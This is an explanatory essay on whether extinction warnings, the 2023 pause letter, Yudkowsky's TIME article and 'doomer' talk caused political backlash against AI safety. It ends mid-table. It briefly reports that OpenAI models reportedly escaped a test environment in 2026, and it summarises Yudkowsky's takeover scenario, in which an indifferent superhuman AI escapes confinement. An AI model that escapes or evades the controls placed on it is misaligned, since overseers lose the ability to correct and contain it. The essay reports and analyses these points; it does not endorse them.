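# Did extinction warnings, pause calls and "doomer" talk cause the backlash against AI safety?

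## How publicity and message can be told apart

Since 2023 a growing number of AI researchers, company heads and campaigners have warned the public that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Over the same period, an opposition has grown whose members often call the people giving these warnings "doomers", a mostly pejorative label that lumps together very different views. Some opponents have spent heavily to defeat the policies that the warnings support. People who share the concern have argued ever since about how much of this opposition they brought on themselves. Anyone who made the danger widely known might have met the same resistance, or it may have been a response to particular things that particular people said.

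The public story begins with OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, releasing the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Within about two weeks of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in TIME for a shutdown that governments should be ready to enforce by air strikes on data centers. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely. On 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi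 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists).

Critics responded at once, many of them researchers who study AI's current effects on people. They pointed to biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that computing consumes, as listed in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Business opponents took longer to organise. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a federal rulebook that stops states from making their own rules, known as preemption. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) named the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the network's largest donors. A rival network, Public First,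 gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards.

By late 2026 the dispute had become a matter of national politics, though not along the lines that anyone had drawn in 2023. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that reached a huge audience, President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction; what worried him, as Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reported, was losing a race with China. In November the Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers with part of that victory, and on the same night voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. A week later Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to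 back a national moratorium on building them, according to Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*

None of that shows what effect extinction warnings had. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Larger shares named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran, and the two writers thought it unclear how far AI had moved the results. The word "backlash" also has two meanings here. Newspapers that wrote of an "AI backlash" in 2026 mostly meant hostility to the industry and its data centers. In arguments about "doomers", it means opposition that a campaign or message provokes against itself: hostility to its authors, organised counter-campaigns, or lower support for the policies they want. Both can rise together,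 since a country can dislike AI companies and "doomers" at once.

### Three framings, and a demand that goes with any of them

Speakers who use the extinction framing present AI risk chiefly as the possible death of all humans or the permanent loss of human control. The Center for AI Safety's sentence is the purest example. Those who use the concrete-harm framing talk about harms that people can already see or picture, such as lost jobs, harm to children or a data center at the edge of town. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) treats the choice between these two framings as a question of how to mobilise the public, and argues that governments will not act until at least some of the public demands it. The security framing is about cyberattack, weapons, terrorism or rival states, and people use it to argue both for restrictions and for speed. A senator may want restrictions for fear that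 terrorists will use a model to design a pathogen, while a president may want faster development for fear that China will build a better model.

A pause call is a demand that developers or governments stop training more powerful systems for a time or until some condition holds. Pause calls often accompany extinction warnings, which makes the two easy to confuse, but each can appear without the other. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 was about extinction and did not ask for a pause. Hawley's moratorium would halt construction, and voters may want that because of their electricity bills, without thinking about extinction. Someone who finds that the public dislikes "the doomer message" therefore still has to work out whether people disliked the claim, the remedy, the tone or the person.

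The framings also do not correspond neatly to camps. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described a conflict forming between people worried about existing social harms and those worried about uncontrollable systems. It called the division a false binary because many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted six groups active in US politics by November 2026, including two kinds of populist who had little part in the disputes of 2023.

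### Four costs that go by one name

Ridicule is the easiest harm to inflict on the people who deliver warnings, and the easiest to document. It also predates the messages usually blamed for it. In 2015 the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, dismissed work on AI safety as "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015) complained about this in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* reported that by 2023 critics were calling the extinction worry a fetish, a pseudo-religion and "criti-hype", while people on the other side dismissed algorithmic bias as a minor matter. Ridicule can lose a scientist a job or keep a politician from taking a meeting without changing what the public thinks.

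Loss of public support means that people who hear the message favour the policy less than they otherwise would. Only polls and experiments can detect this, and a loud reaction in the press is a poor substitute, as research on gay rights in the United States illustrates. Before the Supreme Court heard the 2015 same-sex marriage case, some commentators urged it not to go too far because they feared a surge in anti-gay opinion. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) tested whether such surges happen. *Elite Mobilization*, a later article by Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, argued that what looked like a mass backlash fitted better with leaders and organisations mobilising to stop the change, while research on the wider public found no evidence of the sharp, lasting turn in opinion that the word "backlash" implies.

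That organised lobbying is a separate drawback, and money is a fair measure of it. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, by the count Stan used. Gage used a different tracker, which recorded $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the side that wants light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more. The organised opposition to AI safety is real, but by Gage's figures the groups that want more regulation outspent it.

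Partisan coding, in which people come to associate a position with one party, can happen without reducing overall support. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats favour a law, and the parties are of equal size. If support a year later is 40% among Republicans and 80% among Democrats, the average is still 60%, but the law may now be impossible to pass in any chamber that needs votes from both parties. People in AI worry about the example of climate change. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* says that about half the US public grew more sceptical of human-caused warming while the evidence and expert opinion were converging on it, though it acknowledges that the reasons for the shift are unclear.

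### The worry before anyone went public

People in the field expected a backlash well before 2023. In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many AI safety researchers read, asked in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* why the movement did not fight AI companies as environmentalists fight oil companies. One reason he gave was that shaming AI companies would hurt those most responsive to shame and give the lead to companies that cared less, or to China. Most AI researchers were also neutral or friendly towards safety work at the time, and he feared that a campaign against their field would make them see safety advocates the way "Texas oilmen think of environmentalists", as a faction bent on destroying their way of life.

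Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, thought the AI safety movement had given up too easily on slowing AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described a near-taboo on the subject and suspected that some of it came from discomfort, because asking for slower progress means obstructing other people's projects. She thought the phrase "slowing down AI" also made people think of sabotage, when it could equally mean shared norms on when to hold back a product. Her main reply was that restraint is ordinary. Societies have slowed nuclear energy, human cloning, genetically modified food and a lot of medical research out of caution, some of it probably excessive, and people don't regard those decisions as extremist.

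Alexander was worried about the demand that companies stop. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that mass attention is itself risky, however carefully campaigners speak. Campaigners could in principle stay neutral on other issues, but in practice they hold views on them, those views leak into the platform, and a party that dislikes those views comes to dislike the cause. If Alexander was right, a movement could go public safely by asking for less. But if mass attention is itself the problem, asking for less would help only a little, and the cautious course would be to keep working through experts and officials.

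### Four explanations

According to the publicity explanation, any campaign that gets noticed will draw opponents, because it reaches more people who disagree and takes attention from other causes, whose supporters resent the loss. Part of the 2023 quarrel fits this explanation. Researchers on present harms complained that extinction was hijacking the conversation, and a gentler warning with the same coverage would have drawn just as much attention away from those harms. Lennard (2026) made the same complaint three years later in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

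The message explanation is that particular choices caused the backlash, such as the pause letter, the talk of air strikes, stated probabilities of doom and the use of extinction as the headline. A plausible mechanism is what psychologists call solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes the remedy. Someone who hates the idea of governments shutting down laboratories has a motive to decide that the laboratories are safe.

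The interest explanation is that companies and investors fight rules that would cost them money, whatever campaigners say. The dates give it some support, since Leading the Future appeared more than two years after the warnings of spring 2023. Its most expensive fight of the 2026 cycle was against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act; it spent more than $8.1 million to keep him out of Congress. But Public First, with Anthropic's backing, spent about $15 million on his behalf, so AI companies do not all see their interests the same way. A point in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* also weighs against the simple version of this explanation: talk of extinction can help AI companies attract investors and recruits by making their products sound immensely powerful.

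Finally, the party-cue explanation holds that most voters take their view of an unfamiliar issue from party leaders, and may move away from a view because the other party's leaders hold it. The best-known evidence is again from climate. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) built measures of climate scepticism from nearly 200 opinion polls, going back to 1986, and compared them with measures of news content. They concluded that statements by leading Democrats had pushed Republican voters towards doubt. The usual account blames an industry misinformation campaign, but Merkley and Stecula replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the question that there is little evidence the campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. The party-cue and interest explanations conflict here only over public opinion, because an industry can block a bill without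 persuading voters.

The four explanations part company over what should happen when one thing changes and the rest stays as it was.

| Explanation | Message changes, reach stays the same | Reach changes, message stays the same | A binding bill appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Opposition stays about the same | Opposition rises and falls with reach | Opposition grows only as far as the bill brings more attention |
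| Message | Opposition falls when the offending claim or demand goes | More reach brings more opposition if the message offends, and little if it does not | Little change, unless the bill contains the disliked remedy |
| Business interests | No change | No change, unless attention makes rules more likely | Sharp rise, led by the firms that the bill would bind |
| Party cues | No change, unless leaders respond differently | No change until a party's leaders take a side | Voters divide by party if their leaders do |

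Three real cases come close to the test in the middle column. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared researchers who resigned from leading AI companies and posted warnings as they left. Mrinank Sharma's post, in February 2026, drew roughly 1 million views; Jan Leike's, in May 2024, drew 6.1 million; and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The warnings were broadly similar, but their reach varied a hundredfold.

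This comparison is still a weak test of publicity, because the posts differed in content. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", which is much milder than saying that companies are gambling with everyone's lives. The audience had also changed. Polls showed majorities turning against data centers in February and March 2026, so Coxon addressed a public already angry with the industry, and that anger may explain both why so many people shared his post and how they took it. Lichtenberg also raised the possibility of a cascade, in which a claim gains credibility simply because it keeps appearing, and which can start from something as arbitrary as the timing of an early post. Chance differences in reach would make it easier to tell the explanations apart, because they come close to an experiment in a way that differences driven by the public mood do not.

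The explanations can also all be true, each for a different part of the backlash. Talk of air strikes may account for much of the mockery, threatened profits for the super PACs, and presidential remarks for any gap that opens between the parties. The causes can also follow from one another. A striking message gets attention, which encourages a legislator to write a bill. The bill draws lobbyists, who look for something to quote, and a party leader repeats it. The message then contributed to the outcome, but so did every later step, and a duller message that led to the same bill might have had the same result.

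Similarly, a backlash that follows a message may not have been caused by it. GPT-4 alarmed some people into signing letters, and the same run of progress showed investors how much money was at stake, so warnings and opposition could have grown at the same time without either causing the other. People also tend to remember as mistakes the statements that opponents found worth repeating. An opponent who quotes the passage about air strikes shows that he found it useful, but it is harder to know whether he would otherwise have kept quiet. The think tank that called AI researchers Luddites in 2015 had no such passage to quote.

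## The pause letter and the TIME article of spring 2023

The case that badly chosen messages caused the backlash has to start with two texts that reached the public on 29 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Yudkowsky wrote his article partly as a reply to the letter, which he thought was far too mild. The two texts made different claims and demands, and people complained about them for different reasons.

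### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) made a demand that was narrow on paper. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The rules should ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

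The main reason the signatories gave was that laboratories were racing to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". They also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

The letter asks whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. The first two questions use the concrete-harm framing and the last two come close to the extinction framing, though the word "extinction" appears nowhere in the letter. The policies near the end also address a mix of dangers: new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm, funding for safety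 research, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. The letter is therefore a poor test of the effect of extinction framing alone, because a hostile reader could have been reacting to any of several dangers or to the call for a pause.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, and by 5 May the institute had 27,565. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. Three researchers at DeepMind and the head of Stability AI, which makes image generators, also signed, but the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind did not.

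### Why people signed it

Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter, and WIRED covered their findings that August. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed 143 people, got contributions from 37 and spoke with 21. They gave no exact count of those who signed out of fear of extinction, but wrote that "a few" shared the letter's existential focus, while a large majority did not envision the apocalypse that parts of it warn about.

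Almost none of the signatories they heard from had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he thought AI too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he saw that the names at the top would get the letter noticed. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped to make it easier for companies to justify caution. Others wanted to alert regulators. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few firms. Only some, such as the software researcher James Koppel, worried most about extinction. Koppel thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

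Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was small and self-selected. They had written to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT, so academics are probably overrepresented. People who signed because they feared extinction may also have been more or less eager than others to explain themselves to students. Still, the result is so lopsided that it is hard to describe the signatories as a bloc of believers in doom, which is how much of the public saw them.

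In one of the interviews, Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called the letter the only way to get as much media coverage as it got, and said he did not believe that anyone who signed had expected a pause. People like him used the pause call mainly to be heard, so any political damage it later did came from a demand they had not thought realistic.

### What the critics said

Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers whose work the letter cited. The letter's first footnote begins with "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied within days in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking,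 and had proposed some of them in their paper, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, went through the letter's four questions in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were three of the main risks, but complained that the letter offered a speculative version of each when the problem already existed. The letter warned of floods of deliberate propaganda, but they thought the real trouble was people trusting careless machine output. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later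 found errors in 41. In response to the warning that machines would take every job, they pointed out that companies were already using artists' work without payment and paying people less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text. They also thought the letter helped the companies by presenting their products as far more powerful than they were.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, called the focus on hypothetical risks a distraction from the enforcement needed "in the here and now".

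Other critics objected to the pause itself. Mitchell told Reuters that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI cannot be contained like nuclear weapons or human cloning, because it costs far less and many people know how to build it; a model comparable to GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, opposed a pause because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In July BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised its own letter against the doomsday predictions. It described the proposed pause as unrealistic and as playing "into the hands of bad actors", according to Fortune (2023).

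The Future of Life Institute had answered some of this on 31 March in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which stressed that the call covered only the training of systems beyond GPT-4, which few developers could attempt, and did not affect existing products or most research. That is a fair reply to the laptop argument, since a model of GPT-3's class was well below that threshold. It is a weaker reply to the point about falling costs, because a threshold that only a few companies can reach in one year may be within reach of hundreds some years later. That would be a problem for a long pause, though not for a six-month one.

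The letter offered little to secure China's participation in a pause. It called for all key actors to take part, and one signatory, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had led the drafting of a Beijing statement of AI principles, but his signature did not commit any company. The letter also did not explain how outsiders would verify that a laboratory had stopped. The lack of such mechanisms was still a concern three years later. In July 2026, after OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, rather than asking for a slowdown itself as the 2023 letter had (Fortune, 2026).

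Musk's involvement made the signatories' position harder to defend. Reuters pointed out that his foundation was a major donor to the institute, and by July he had started his own AI company, xAI.

The letter's critics wanted opposite things. Myers West and the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers wanted governments to act against AI companies immediately, while Schmidt feared losing ground to a rival state. Counting all of this criticism as one backlash hides that the first group might have joined a campaign for most of the letter's policies if it had left out nonhuman minds.

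### Whether present harms lost attention

The distraction charge rests on a plausible mechanism. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. A June 2023 editorial in Nature, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, added that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which weakens the arguments for regulating the firms that build it.

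Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, noticed in late 2023 that people on both sides were asserting an answer without looking for evidence. He examined five kinds of evidence, starting with government policy, where he found little sign that present harms were being neglected. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills on issues such as deepfakes and workers' rights. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald gave this less weight because the organisers had said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms.

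His second kind of evidence was Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He assumed that general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and present harms, and used a statistical model to estimate any remaining effect of interest in extinction on interest in present harms. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches on copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, rose by 0.3, and those for Emily Bender by 0.4.

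Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it. Their organisations did well with donors too. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Grunewald's fifth strand was environmentalism, where few people complain that attention to climate change distracts from habitat loss. He thought the comparison weak because hardly anyone in that movement cares only about the more immediate harm.

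Grunewald admitted that each strand of evidence was weak on its own, and disclosed that he stood closer to the people who worry about extinction. The most serious difficulty is that GPT-4 raised interest in everything to do with AI, so critics of present harms may have gained attention in 2023 and still gained less than they would have without the extinction warnings. His model tries to allow for this, but it cannot account for influences he did not measure, and foundations often settle their grants months before they announce them. The evidence counts against the strong form of the charge, that present harms stopped getting attention. Experiments that show people one message or another come closer to testing the weaker form, that present harms got less attention than they otherwise would have.

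It may not have mattered much politically who was right. A researcher who believed the Future of Life Institute had taken her audience had a reason to oppose the institute, even if her audience was growing.

### The argument in TIME

Yudkowsky had spent two decades trying to persuade people that advanced AI was dangerous, much of that time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The institute's executive director, Nate Soares, signed the pause letter, but Yudkowsky declined to. He wrote in TIME that he hadn't signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

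He argued that the threshold that matters is the point at which AI becomes smarter than people, and that a laboratory might cross it without noticing. In his view, developers do not understand what happens inside their systems and do not know how to make one care about human life. The likely outcome is therefore an AI that is indifferent to people and uses the matter they are made of for something else. People opposing it would be as outmatched as the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. It would not stay confined to computers, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that anyone can email to them. If developers built such a system under anything like current conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

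He then argued that engineers, who usually learn from failures, would get no second attempt, because the first failure would leave no one alive to learn from it. OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe, and DeepMind, he said, had no plan at all. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from its first ideas to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could easily take half as long, and that a six-month pause would therefore change almost nothing.

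He based the article's demands on that estimate. He wanted governments to agree on an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for their own militaries. They should shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and track the sale of every specialised chip. Finally, if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building such a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph he wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

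The strike is therefore a last resort for enforcing an international ban, and governments would order it. The clause about it takes up nine of the article's nearly 2,000 words. The conclusion is hard to object to for readers who accept everything before it, including the near certainty of death, but other readers will see a writer who would risk nuclear war over a computer program. Few remedies seem more likely to provoke solution aversion.

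### Laughter at the White House

The article came up at a White House briefing within a day. On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, first about the letter and then about the article (White House, 2023). When Doocy said that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted regulation, Jean-Pierre gave a routine answer, pointing to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, and to work under way on AI risks. But when he quoted the article's line that everyone on Earth would die and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good", the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," he went on. "But is it?" Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* reports that she ended the exchange by calling the question "pretty dramatic" and thanking him for the drama.

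The most public ridicule that week was about the claim that everyone would die and Doocy's deadpan delivery of it. He did not mention air strikes, which counts against putting all the blame on the notorious sentence about them. Jean-Pierre also said in the same exchange that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, so the laughter did not amount to a rejection. When asked about the letter, she cited a document about civil rights, the issue that critics had accused the letter's warning of crowding out.

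People who already worried about AI argued over the article too. Some expected it to damage their credibility with AI researchers who were sympathetic to safety but liked their work. Others thought the policy reckless, arguing that someone 99% sure of doom might accept a greater risk of nuclear war to avert it, but someone who puts the chance below 20% should not. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky had merely been honest about what treating AI like nuclear proliferation would mean. A few hoped for a positive radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. One reader showed the article to friends outside the field. One friend thought a drastic slowdown made sense if experts were this afraid, while another wanted safeguards but found the writing overwrought.

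Yudkowsky published a clarification on 30 March, writing that every law ultimately rests on force, that honest writers admit this, and that people who presented his call for a treaty as a call for "violence" were punishing him for candour. To distinguish lawful from unlawful force, he said he thought some zoning laws were wrong but did not endorse shooting the councillor who enforced them. In a second clarification on 31 March, he denied having proposed a nuclear first strike. He meant the risk that a country would retaliate with nuclear weapons after the allies bombed its data center with conventional ones. He wanted the allies to announce their threat in advance because he thought vagueness about such things had helped start both world wars. He also said he did not expect any government to adopt the policy.

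The need to clarify twice in two days shows how quickly readers had separated the sentence from the treaty. Opponents kept using it without that context. Marc Andreessen, later a donor to Leading the Future, wrote in a June 2023 essay that the people warning about AI were already calling for physical violence. In November, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* celebrated the reaction and traced the spread of extinction talk to letters calling for pauses and to television interviews. The column appeared about a week after Biden's executive order, when the government had just begun to place demands on developers, so its timing fits the interest explanation about as well as the message explanation.

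### Is it fair to call this advocating violence?

The case for the charge is that Yudkowsky recommended that governments be ready to bomb data centers in countries that had not agreed to his ban, which would kill some of the people who work there. His critics noted, and he conceded, that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, so calling the proposal "enforcement" makes it sound more routine than it is. The precedent he cited, Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, was an attack by one state on another. He had also accepted a risk of nuclear war, which could kill far more people than an attack on any data center.

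But in ordinary speech, "advocating violence" suggests encouraging individuals to hurt people, which he did not propose. Many respectable policies depend on a threat of military force. A politician who says the United States should stop a hostile state from building a nuclear weapon, by bombing if necessary, may be wrong or reckless, but few people would accuse her of inciting violence. A threat that works also never has to be carried out. If every large country shared his belief about the danger, most would probably give up their data centers long before any airstrike.

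The charge accurately describes Yudkowsky's policy, which includes war as a last resort, but it is misleading about what he wanted his readers to do. A fair critic would say that he advocated threatening war against countries outside a treaty, and would then argue about whether the danger justifies that threat. Yudkowsky invited that argument in his first clarification. He also predicted there that the looser accusation might encourage terrorism, presumably because it does not clearly distinguish a government's act from a private one.

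### The attacks of 2026

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a man from Texas with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. Their newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, had also reported online messages in which the man called for "Luigi-ing" technology chiefs, an allusion to the shooting of a health-insurance executive in New York in 2024.

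That summer, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). New details about his mental health emerged when he appeared in court in July (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). By then the judge had only set a date for a preliminary hearing, so no court had decided what he did or why.

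Ellis and colleagues attributed the rise in threats to mounting opposition to AI in general and did not blame extinction warnings. The other incidents they described have little in common. Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he had come to warn someone. In the same month, another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as "punishment" for what he considered a theft, a grievance unrelated to extinction.

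The reference to the 2024 shooting suggests that the Texas suspect's model was a lone attacker taking revenge on a company, whereas Yudkowsky's article describes governments acting together under a treaty. Someone who sincerely believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could still decide to use violence, whatever the person who persuaded him says about lawful force. Showing that this happened would require evidence from the manifesto or the trial about what the suspect had read and believed. The firebombing of an AI executive's home three years after the article appeared does not establish that link.

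### A warning without a remedy

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement two months after the letter. The statement was only 22 words long, by Popular Science's count. Meyer (2023) noted that day that many leading figures had signed it after not signing the March letter. Vice reported that the organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

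The statement was easier to sign because it proposed no remedy. A company head could agree that extinction was a serious risk without promising to stop anything. Critics also had less to attack, because there was no proposed pause to call unworkable or helpful to China.

| | Pause letter, March | TIME article, March | One-sentence statement, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Death of everyone | Extinction |
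| Demand | Six-month pause above GPT-4, by government order if necessary | Indefinite worldwide ban, with military force as a last resort | None beyond making the risk a priority |
| Names behind it | Academics and technologists, including Musk | Yudkowsky alone | Heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Hinton, Bengio and others |
| Main complaints | Hype, distraction, no mechanism, help to China | Ridicule, advocating violence, risk of nuclear war | Hype, distraction, company self-interest |

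The charges of hype and distraction persisted, however. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing from history that people should worry less about a technology than about those who control it. That objection has more force against a statement signed by the people in control. Vice reported a similar complaint from researchers and ethicists, who said some of the signatories had created the problems their statement drew attention away from. With the laboratory heads' support, the warning was difficult to dismiss as the work of cranks, but critics could more easily call it advertising.

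This contrast is the closest thing to a test of the message explanation in 2023. Once the demand for a pause was gone, complaints about it stopped, but complaints about the talk of extinction continued. That suggests the hostility had two separate sources, and that campaigners could remove one by asking for less. But the test is rough, because the signatories and the circumstances had changed along with the text. Hinton had left Google earlier in May, and the press had been covering the subject for two months. Some of the critics had also already objected to the letter. Narayanan did so in March, and would probably have been suspicious of any second warning from the same circles.

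A history of reactions can establish who objected, to which words, and in what order. For instance, the distraction charge came from people who wanted stricter rules, and the mention of air strikes did not prompt the White House press corps's laughter. But the history can't establish how people would have reacted if TIME's editors had cut the sentence about air strikes, or if the institute had asked for audits and watermarks without a pause. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the letter's signatories that misinformation, labour and safety were among the main risks of AI, so they might have welcomed a letter confined to those, though such a letter might not have made the news.

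## Talk of the probability of doom and the word "doomer"

Since the quarrel over two published texts, the pause letter and the TIME article, much of the argument has centered on the expressions "p(doom)" and "doomer". People who worry about AI ask for each other's p(doom) to compare their estimates of the danger, and their opponents call them doomers. If extinction talk caused the backlash, we would expect opponents to use the label only for people who spoke of extinction.

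### From an in-joke to the Senate

P(doom) imitates the notation of probability theory, in which P(X) is the chance that X happens. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to write it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI gather. In 2010 he advised readers interested in "p(DOOM)" not to consult a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their dollars to save the world. By late 2021 safety researchers were using the expression seriously, and the press adopted it after GPT-4 came out.

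The term p(doom) reached Congress on 6 December 2023. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, introduced that day's forum for senators and experts as one on long-term risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, asked all the participants for their p(doom), according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). One participant called the scene "kind of surreal". The answers varied widely, some people declined to give one, and Schumer did not share his own. He said that some participants had been less alarmed than he expected. The next day, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained the term to a general audience and said that a high number "means you're a doomer".

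*The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) reported that asking people for their probability of doom had become almost common in Silicon Valley and was happening elsewhere too. Many well-known people had answered the question.

| Person | Date | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, safety researcher | May 2023 | About 50% | Humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI; about 20% for extinction |
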